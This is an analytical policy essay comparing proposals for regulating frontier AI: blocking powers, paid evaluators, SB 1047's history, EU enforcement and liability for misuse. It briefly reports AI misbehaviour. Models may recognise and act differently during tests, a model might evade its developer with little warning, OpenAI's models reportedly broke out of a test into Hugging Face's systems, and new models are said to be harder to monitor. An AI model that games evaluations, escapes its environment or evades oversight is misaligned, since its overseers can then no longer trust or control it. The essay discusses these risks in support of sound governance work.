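A company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in the framework. The main parts match: testing, published findings, independent evaluation and some power to block. But the draft is narrower in several ways. The framework defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", while the draft allows a block only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent. Under the framework, a missing or inadequate evaluation is itself a ground for action, while under the draft only the danger is. The draft also drops automated AI research from the list of causes.

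The two documents are also hard to reconcile on state law. In June Anthropic said that Congress should displace state rules only if it enacted a federal regime at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in the framework, and only for the specific functions that regime took over. The draft would override state rules on functions of that sort, namely risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it is doubtful that the draft is rigorous enough to meet Anthropic's condition. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

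### Amodei's essay of 30 November

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for considerably more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed five elements for a law, two of which would create blocking powers.

Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026).

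A qualified agency, such as CAISI, would also set capability thresholds. It could block a developer from training or deploying a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security. In September Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. He did not propose values for the thresholds.

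Parekh thinks the two powers together amount to "something close to a license to train". That is right for models above a threshold, where the developer would have to show enough progress on safety to proceed. Companies would not need permission for models below it, so how much of the industry would need permission depends on threshold numbers that nobody has specified.

Amodei's other new idea doesn't require a finding of danger. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work, and the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A fixed wait gives officials little room for favouritism because it is the same for every developer, but the power to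 extend it gives them some.

The wait probably would not slow AI much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were small because researchers carried on with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". The estimate depends on assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but the reason for the small delays is plausible. The wait would also give evaluators time with a new AI before it starts changing its successors, a benefit the estimate does not measure.

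The essay's proposal would let the government act earlier than the draft bill would, on a lower standard of danger, and inside the company as well as at release. It also reverses the draft bill's position on state law. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

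### Private supervisors

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google proposed an industry body called a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which AI companies would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board, and it could pay market salaries to attract experts. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards.

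Professional auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. They would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings before the final report went to the FARO in confidence. Audits of whether the models themselves are safe would come later, once standards exist. It is hard to judge how strongly Google supports compulsory rules. The white paper compares the FARO to bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", but Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary".

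Hassabis called on 14 July for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Thomas (2026), who had proposed such a body in April, says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Treasury Secretary Bessent wants one too. FINRA can suspend or expel a brokerage, which may then appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Google does not expressly propose an equivalent power over models. Pielemeier and colleagues therefore describe Google's plan as certification rather than a discretionary power to block.

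Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors and verifiers can only report on a developer's precautions. The commerce secretary holds the emergency power to block a model and can use it without first going to a judge. According to LawAI, Bullock's institute, the Act was the main part of a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan had negotiated for months.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a larger role for private supervisors. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would write the detailed rules and compete to find the cheapest effective methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that failed.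 The FRONTIER Act's verifiers partly resemble these regulators. They are also private, licensed and answerable for outcomes, but the government keeps the power to stop a model.

| Design | Who can stop a model | Grounds | Speed and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | An agency or a court, as legislators choose | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Fast court review; perhaps a provisional order |
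| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk above $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries | Evaluator reports within 72 hours; judge decides before any suspension |
| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | A qualified agency | Unacceptable risk, or capability that outruns safety | Defined administrative process |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary acts directly after making a finding |
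| Google's FARO | Nobody expressly | None stated | Developer attests before release; auditors report yearly |
| Regulatory markets | A licensed private regulator, under its own rules | Failure to meet the government's chosen outcomes | Depends on the regulator; the state supervises it |

### One dangerous model under each design

Suppose a very large developer plans to launch a model called Heron in 14 days. An outside evaluator finds that Heron can guide someone with ordinary biology training through steps in making a dangerous pathogen that usually require an expert. The developer replies that its filters catch nearly all such requests. The evaluator does not believe this claim because it has defeated the filters several times.

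Under a licence, Heron's release would be delayed while officials decided who was right. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would have grounds to act if the evaluator concluded that the risk was significant even with the filters on. A finding based only on tests without filters would not be enough. The company's lawyers could also argue that the wording "as deployed" rules out any violation before launch day. Legislators could fix this by adding models that a company is about to deploy. They would also need to require the evaluator to report at once, because the framework sets no deadline for telling the agency.

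Under the October draft, the Commerce Department would hear within three days of the evaluator finishing its assessment, which leaves 11 days before Heron's release to prepare a case and persuade a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two, so the timetable is tight but workable. The two sides would argue in court over the word "imminent". The department would say that the risk begins when Heron reaches the public in 11 days. The developer would say that an attacker would still need months of laboratory work, and that no attack is in sight. A judge could reasonably accept either reading, and if the developer won, Heron would go on sale.

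Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would face the same argument. The secretary could suspend Heron on finding that the risk was imminent, and the developer could be fined up to $10 million a day for defying the order. If the secretary was unsure that the risk was imminent, the fallback would be an ordinary penalty for inadequate precautions. The Act's definition of adequate mitigation would let the developer argue in its defence that Heron's benefits to medicine outweigh its risks. The fines, up to $1 million a day for each violation, might not deter it either. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, the minimum for a very large developer, takes in nearly $14 million a day.

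Google's body would probably not stop the launch. The developer would attest that it had followed its own safety framework, and if the framework required only filters, the attestation would be true. The next annual audit might come months later, and the auditors would check documents. Google also wants companies to give the government early access to models that are strong in sensitive areas, but the June executive order selects models for early access by their hacking ability, so officials might never see Heron.

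In a regulatory market, the evaluator could itself be the developer's licensed regulator. If its rules allowed, it could block a launch the same day, which would be faster than going to court. But the developer could threaten to switch to a more lenient regulator, unless the state banned switching during a dispute.

An agency of the kind Amodei described in November would have the broadest power to act. It could act before danger was imminent if it judged that the risk was unacceptable or that Heron's biological ability had passed a threshold without matching safeguards. It could also restrict Heron inside the company, where an employee or a thief might misuse it. This assumes that the agency had already set a sensible threshold for biology and had staff who could tell whether Heron had crossed it.

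Whichever authority decides whether to block a model, the developer could launch it early, before the decision is made. If the developer published the weights, the authority could not recall them. A short automatic hold, starting when an evaluator reports a serious danger, would prevent an early launch, but it would also let a private evaluator delay any launch by several days.

### Evaluators whom developers pay

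The October draft lets companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that this creates a conflict of interest. The ban on payment by result removes only the crudest part of this conflict, because a lenient evaluator is still more likely to get next year's contract.

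The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported that these auditors often recorded emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For about half the plants in the study, the researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a common pool and have others recheck some readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

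The problem is probably worse for AI. The researchers in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions again, but there is no agreed measure of how much a model helps with a biological weapon, so a lenient evaluator is harder to catch.

Anthropic's framework anticipates much of this objection. It warns against "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, disclosing financial ties, and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take jobs at a developer. These measures resemble those that worked in Gujarat. But Anthropic presented them only as possibilities, and the draft bill reportedly allows developers to pay evaluators directly. Legislators could answer most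 of the objection by adding random assignment and pooled fees to the draft.

Industry funding for oversight is tolerable if companies cannot choose their overseer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded mainly by fees from those banks, and Amodei offers bank supervision as the model for the evaluators he proposes placing inside AI companies. Banking also shows the risk of letting companies choose. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its bank's charter to move to another federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also depended on fees and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year. The switch did not cause its bad loans, but Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

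In a regulatory market, developers choose among competing regulators, so they can choose a lax one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw a lax regulator's licence. That could work for frequent harms such as fraud, because a lax regulator's clients would soon have worse records than others. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless regulator and a careful one could have identical records for years. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

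Reputation offers some protection. An evaluator that cleared a model which later caused a disaster would be out of business, and evaluators who publish their reviews open their reasoning to criticism from rivals. METR, a research nonprofit that Anthropic invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, publicly estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The estimate was awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slower pace. Still, a company that invites an evaluator can limit what the evaluator sees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The legal right of access in Anthropic's framework therefore matters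 at least as much as who pays the evaluator.

### Whether a high damage trigger acts too late

Under the draft, a judge could suspend a model that had hurt nobody, because the draft requires only a risk of 50 deaths. Truthout's headline could give the impression that the deaths must happen first. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* observes that the figure resembles the one in California's SB 53. But California uses the figure to define which risks companies must plan for and report on, while the draft uses it to define when the government may step in. A high figure does more harm in the draft, because officials would have no power to block a model whose danger fell below it.

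The 50-person threshold hardly matters for biological weapons, because a model that gave real help with a pathogen would put far more people at risk. The requirement that the risk be imminent caused the delay in the Heron case. Biological attacks take a long time to prepare, and the government may not learn of one until switching off a model would no longer help. Loss of control presents the same difficulty, because a model that was going to evade its developer might show few signs beforehand.

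The size of the trigger matters more for cyberattacks. Criminals could use one model for hundreds of separate thefts that together cost several billion dollars, with no single theft near the trigger. SB 53 counts only the damage from one incident, and if the draft did the same, a judge could not add the thefts together. A model that only sped up research on its successors would not meet the trigger, as long as it caused no attack and stayed within its developer's controls.

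Congress could replace "imminent" with the framework's word, "material", and let the government act earlier. Anthropic could defend the higher trigger as protection against another suspension like Lutnick's in June, whether caused by panic or politics, but the draft already requires the department to convince an independent judge, which protects companies against arbitrary action.

The framework also includes a better answer to the conflict between speed and proof, the order that lapses unless a court upholds it. Officials could stop Heron on the evaluator's evidence alone, but would then have, say, three weeks to prove their case or let the launch go ahead. A false alarm would cost the developer three weeks of sales, which matters in a market where companies are only a few months apart. But in November, when nobody had found anything wrong, Anthropic volunteered to lose at least six weeks.

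## Prescribed safety tests and enforcement before harm

Anyone with the power to block a model needs a standard to judge it by. Lawmakers can write that standard as a test, a result or a process. In 2024 Anthropic and SB 1047's drafters disagreed about which of these to use, and about whether California should enforce the standard before any harm had occurred.

### Tests, results and processes

A legislature worried about biological weapons could prescribe a test, for example by requiring every developer to ask its model the same 300 questions about handling viruses and banning the release of any model that answers too many correctly. It could prescribe a result by banning the release of any model that gives significant help to someone making a biological weapon, and let developers decide how to comply. Or it could prescribe a process by requiring each developer to write down how it will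 look for the danger and what it will do if it finds it, and then follow that plan.

A law can require a test, a result or a process. Inspectors can easily check whether a model passed a test, but the questions may leak into its training data or fail to measure the skill that matters. Requiring a result covers dangers that nobody listed, but until harm occurs the developer and the state can keep arguing about whether a model meets the standard. A required process can change as developers learn more, but a developer with a bad plan can still comply. SB 53 mainly prescribes a process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the July 2025 draft set no particular standards for developers' plans. The draft only required developers to explain whether and how they assessed and reduced catastrophic risks.

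Pre-harm enforcement means penalties or court orders for inadequate safety measures before any damage has occurred. A legislature can choose how much of it to include in any of these rules. Under a process rule, for instance, officials might punish only companies that have no plan, as Anthropic preferred in 2024, or also companies whose plans are too weak.

### SB 1047 in its first versions

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed the version of 20 March 2024, which required a developer to decide, before training a large model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as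 making it much easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury, even though it was a forecast about a model that did not exist yet. A developer that made an honest mistake could stay within the law by reporting the error and taking the model out of operation until it complied.

A developer that could not make the determination had to install safeguards, including a means of shutting the model down, and follow all "covered guidance". This included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency) and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, as well as industry best practice and any safety practice that experts in universities or nonprofits generally recognised. Two of these sources could easily have conflicted, and the developer still had to follow both.

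By June, amendments had removed the determination from the bill. Instead, every developer of a covered model would write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained that the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and had to name specific tests that would be enough to give that assurance. Each developer would therefore choose its own tests for meeting the legislature's standard, but would have to commit to them before training.

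From 2028, the bill would have required developers to get a certificate from an outside auditor, accredited by the Frontier Model Division, before releasing a model. The committee denied that the bill created a licensing regime, and no official would have approved individual models, but the auditors would have had much the same power as a licensing officer.

The attorney general could seek an order to shut down or delete a model only after harm or when the public faced an imminent risk. The committee mentioned no such limit on civil penalties, which could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $100 million on a model, excluding labour, could therefore have owed $10 million for an inadequate protocol, even if its model had harmed nobody.

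### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

Anthropic objected to this combination in its letter of 23 July. Its argument runs as follows:

- Nobody knows yet which precautions work. Anthropic's own safety framework had proved ambiguous even though its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting it.
- Officials would therefore be guessing. The Frontier Model Division would have a broad and vague mandate to define standards, no experience of building frontier models, and perhaps a political agenda.
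- Wrong rules would lock the industry into poor practice, and companies would spend their effort on requirements that did not prevent catastrophes.
- Developers understand their own systems best. The state should therefore make them answer for actual catastrophes and let them work out how to prevent one.

Without deterrence, Anthropic's argument would be a case for doing nothing. Anthropic thought deterrence should appeal even to people who doubted the danger, because they could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

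Anthropic's narrower points about testing are easier to accept. It argued that because a training run can last for months, a developer cannot list every test beforehand and should use any better test it discovers partway through. It also warned that a court could read the bill as barring outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it.

Its proposal had a gap, because the state could not have challenged the content of a protocol before harm. A company could have published a protocol that covered hacking but ignored biology, followed it, and broken no law until its model was about to cause an epidemic.

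### The August amendments

Wiener announced amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, summarised them for the bill's supporters in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. According to his summary, the amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. They let developers record their tests before release instead of before training, and they removed the penalty of perjury. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. A developer would have to take the precautions a reasonable person would take, rather than vouch for how its model would turn out.

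The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) kept some of the result standard by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a catastrophe. It also required developers to write their protocols clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the developers had followed them, keep records that would let others repeat their tests, and hire an auditor every year from 2026.

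In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how its protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This was a sensible answer to the fear of locking the industry into poor practice, because the standard would rise as companies improved their methods, without anyone amending the law. The comparison would work less well if all the leading companies were careless, but it was only one factor among several.

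The revision also reversed the limits on enforcement. Fines now required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could ask a court at any time to order a developer to comply with any part of the law. Calvin defended this power by arguing that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

| Version of SB 1047 | What the developer had to do | Who influenced the standard | What the state could do before harm |
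|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Certify that the model had no hazardous capability, or follow all covered guidance | Frontier Model Division, federal agency, industry, outside experts | Fine the developer; seek a shutdown only if the risk was imminent |
| June 2024 | Give "reasonable assurance" and name the tests before training | Frontier Model Division and the auditors it accredited | Fine the developer; seek a shutdown only if the risk was imminent |
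| Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | Publish and follow a protocol of its own choosing | The developer | Act on a missing or neglected protocol, a false statement or an imminent catastrophe |
| August 2024, as passed | Take reasonable care and undergo a yearly audit | Courts, auditors, Government Operations Agency | Fine the developer only if the risk was imminent; seek a court order for any violation |

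In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Amodei, who signed the letter, thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. He was still concerned that the state might influence protocols indirectly, because the Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for the auditors who judged whether developers had taken reasonable care. He also called the attorney general's power to seek court orders "a vector for overreach".

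In the same letter, Amodei argued against relying on publication alone, because companies could then announce very weak safety plans and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. He preferred rules that could adapt quickly, and considered prescriptive ones premature but thought they might become appropriate in as little as two or three years. He also expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years, so by his own estimates the danger could arrive before the prescriptive rules.

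### The veto

The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August. According to his office, Senator Scott Wiener called it a light-touch measure that put into law promises the largest companies had already made. Those promises are a problem for Anthropic's argument, because if the companies knew enough to promise these precautions, they presumably knew enough to accept a duty to take reasonable care. The best reply is that a company can revise a promise as it learns more, but must obey a law until the law changes.

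Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September for different reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on large systems even when they did basic tasks. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

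Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and said that safety protocols "must be adopted", so he did not adopt Anthropic's case against acting before harm. His complaint about basic tasks is weak for this type of risk. A general-purpose model that writes recipes can also answer questions about pathogens, so its ordinary use reveals little about what it could help someone do. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

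### Fixed tests go out of date

More recent evidence supports Anthropic's suspicion of prescribed tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, used to be a standard measure of how well models write code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. The share of faulty problems in the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI audited only the hard ones, but those it identified make up about a sixth of the set.

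Prior exposure to a test makes a model look more capable than it is, while a faulty check makes it look less capable. The faulty check is the worse problem in a test for dangerous abilities, because officials would pass a model that could do the dangerous task.

A model may also behave differently during a test, as Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute far less during them than on the road. A model could do something similar without anyone at the company intending it.

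However, SB 1047 as passed did not prescribe any particular test. Even the June draft let developers choose their tests, although it made them choose too early. A model that recognises an official test may well recognise its developer's tests too, so the evidence that models recognise tests also counts against Anthropic's preferred approach, in which developers write their own plans.

### The 95% claim

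In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had several times seen the problem with fixed lists of safety requirements in its own voluntary policy. He thought that a company that sets itself such a list will very likely put 95% of its compliance effort into requirements that matter very little, and that some of the biggest risks will turn out not to be on the list. He added that a company can change a voluntary policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

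Amodei gave the figure as a likely outcome of having a rigid list, not as a measurement, and he did not say how Anthropic had counted the effort or which requirements had proved useless. It is best read as an experienced manager's way of saying "nearly all". Such rules would bind his own company, but by then he was arguing for stricter regulation, which makes it less likely that he exaggerated to avoid it.

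The claim is a good argument against detailed checklists but a poor one against SB 1047's final version, which required reasonable care and annual reviews of developers' protocols. It also weakens another part of Anthropic's case, because Anthropic knew more about its models than any official did when it wrote its own list, and it still chose requirements that mattered little. Being able to rewrite the policy probably made that mistake easier to correct.

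### What follows if nobody knows best practice

If nobody knows which precautions work, officials should not prescribe them, but the public has no more reason to trust a plan that a company writes for itself. Anthropic's proposal also depended on knowing which precautions work, since a developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards". After a disaster, a court would have had to decide what those were, and might have judged by hindsight. Anthropic expected best practice to emerge as companies experimented. That may happen with frequent problems such as jailbreaks, where a company learns within days that a safeguard has failed. It is much less likely with catastrophes, which are too rare for companies to learn from by trial and error.

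An official can also recognise a missing precaution without knowing the best one. In 2024 experts could reasonably disagree about how to measure a model's help with biological weapons, but few would have defended a leading developer that did not check at all. Amodei acknowledged in his August letter that some companies still had no safety protocol and that others were vague about theirs. Legislators could therefore have set a minimum requirement that developers test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and act on the results, and let them choose the methods. This would have caught the company in the earlier example that ignored biology.

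Anthropic's fear of lasting damage is well founded when a legislature writes the test into law. American law began requiring drug companies to test new medicines on animals in 1938, and Congress did not remove the requirement until 2022, when scientists already had alternatives to some of the tests. In his 2026 essay, Amodei similarly urges drug regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of existing trials. But an agency can usually revise its guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law. In 2024 Anthropic wanted to abolish the office that would have revised the guidance. That was consistent with its opposition to prescribed standards, but anyone who wants a minimum standard has reason to keep such an office.

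More basically, punishing companies afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that sceptics could ignore a risk at their own peril, but left out that most of the peril would fall on other people. The company cannot have thought deterrence was enough, since it would have let the state intervene when a catastrophe was imminent. It therefore disagreed with Wiener mainly about how early the state should be able to act, and on what evidence.

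By 2026 Amodei had moved closer to Wiener's view. In June he wrote that regulators should treat frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. He explained that two years earlier it had been unclear what form the risks would take and how to test for them, but that the risks were now "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how dangerous frontier models could be for cybersecurity.

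This is a reason to act sooner, but it differs from the condition Amodei set in 2024, that best practice should be better established. A model's ability to break into banks proves that the danger exists but doesn't show which precautions work. His change of mind makes sense if one weighs the harm from imperfect rules against the harm from having none, which grows as models become more dangerous. He could have made the same comparison in 2024, when he already thought serious misuse might be only a year away.

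### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest in turning a process rule into law. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act describes these duties broadly, so the European Commission published a more detailed code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

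The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A developer that signs it must write a safety framework, examine a set list of risks, and decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept. It must then test its models, normally with help from independent evaluators, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office when it brings a model to market. The developer sets its own limits but has to justify them to officials. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

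The code lets officials find a developer's precautions inadequate before any harm occurs, which is roughly the power that Anthropic opposed in California. Anthropic signed the code anyway, as did OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Google signed with reservations, warning that parts of the Act and the code could slow the release of models in Europe and expose trade secrets.

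Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not expressly require them to hire outside evaluators. But Kaplan did not propose a version that Meta would have signed, and Meta must still obey the Act, so by refusing it only gave up the simplest way to prove that it does.

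Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Since xAI was willing to reject the parts it disliked, its signature suggests that it did not find the safety chapter too burdensome. But the signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so companies risked little by signing for the first year.

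### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the office had been very cooperative until then but now expected companies to have their documents ready.

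One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq. Officials can spot a missing document without any expertise in AI, and that check alone turned up dozens of companies. This suggests that penalties for having no plan, the kind Anthropic accepted in 2024, would be more than a formality.

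Judging whether precautions are good enough is harder, and the Commission has not yet shown that it can. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including their number, any effects on the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

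In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several European nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow its questions with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Their request implies that the Commission had not yet used these powers. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a company could write an excellent framework, report that it had followed it, and face no further inquiry.

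To do that checking, the Commission needs people who understand frontier models, and Anthropic doubted that a Californian agency would have them. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for whistleblowers and companies that build on the models to report problems. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the office can run its own evaluation of the model.

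## Liability when someone else misuses the model

The AI Office can act before anything has gone wrong, whereas liability requires a developer to pay damages only after someone is hurt and sues successfully. In 2024 Anthropic relied on the prospect of such lawsuits to keep companies careful. But many of the feared catastrophes involve downstream misuse, meaning harm done by a user or later modifier of a model rather than by its developer. For example, a terrorist might get a model's help with a pathogen, or a gang might use one to break into a hospital's computers.

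### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose that Heron, the invented model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, goes on sale and someone uses it to start an outbreak. Under the ordinary American law of negligence, a victim who sues the developer has to prove four things besides the injury:

- Duty: the developer owed the victim a duty to take care. People generally owe one when their own conduct creates a risk, but courts hesitate to make anyone answer for what a stranger chooses to do.
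- Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- Causation in fact: the outbreak would not have happened without Heron.
- Legal cause: the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm is close enough for the law to recognise. A deliberate crime in between often breaks that link, and lawyers then call the crime a superseding cause.

The last rule has an exception. A crime does not break the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves the front door unlocked in a building with a history of robberies may have to compensate a tenant who is robbed in the hallway.

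Courts have applied that exception narrowly to makers of ordinary goods. After terrorists attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 with a bomb made partly from fertiliser, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued the fertiliser makers. It argued that they could have used an additive to make their product harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, holding that the makers had no duty to do so and had not legally caused the bombing.

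Similar disputes about AI have begun. The family of a school shooting victim is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT told the shooter how to use a firearm and when an attack would cause the most casualties (Transformer, *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*). State officials have also investigated the company over a shooting in April 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged a crime, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI by mid-June (Faegre Drinker, *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration*, 2026).

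OpenAI's defence is relevant to causation, because someone who could have found the same facts elsewhere might have committed the crime anyway. The defence works for facts in a library, but much less well for a model that can spot why a novice's experiment failed and tell him how to fix it.

### Reasonable care and strict liability

Under a reasonable care standard, a defendant pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) notes that American law applies strict liability to oil spills and nuclear accidents.

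Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove breach but must still prove causation, and a court could decide that the criminal's act broke the causal link. A legislature that wants developers to pay for misuse therefore has to write that into the law, whichever standard it chooses.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) how either standard can make a company careful. Under negligence, a company meets the standard of care if courts set it correctly, because the precautions cost less than the damages. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm, so it weighs the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent and reaches the same level of care.

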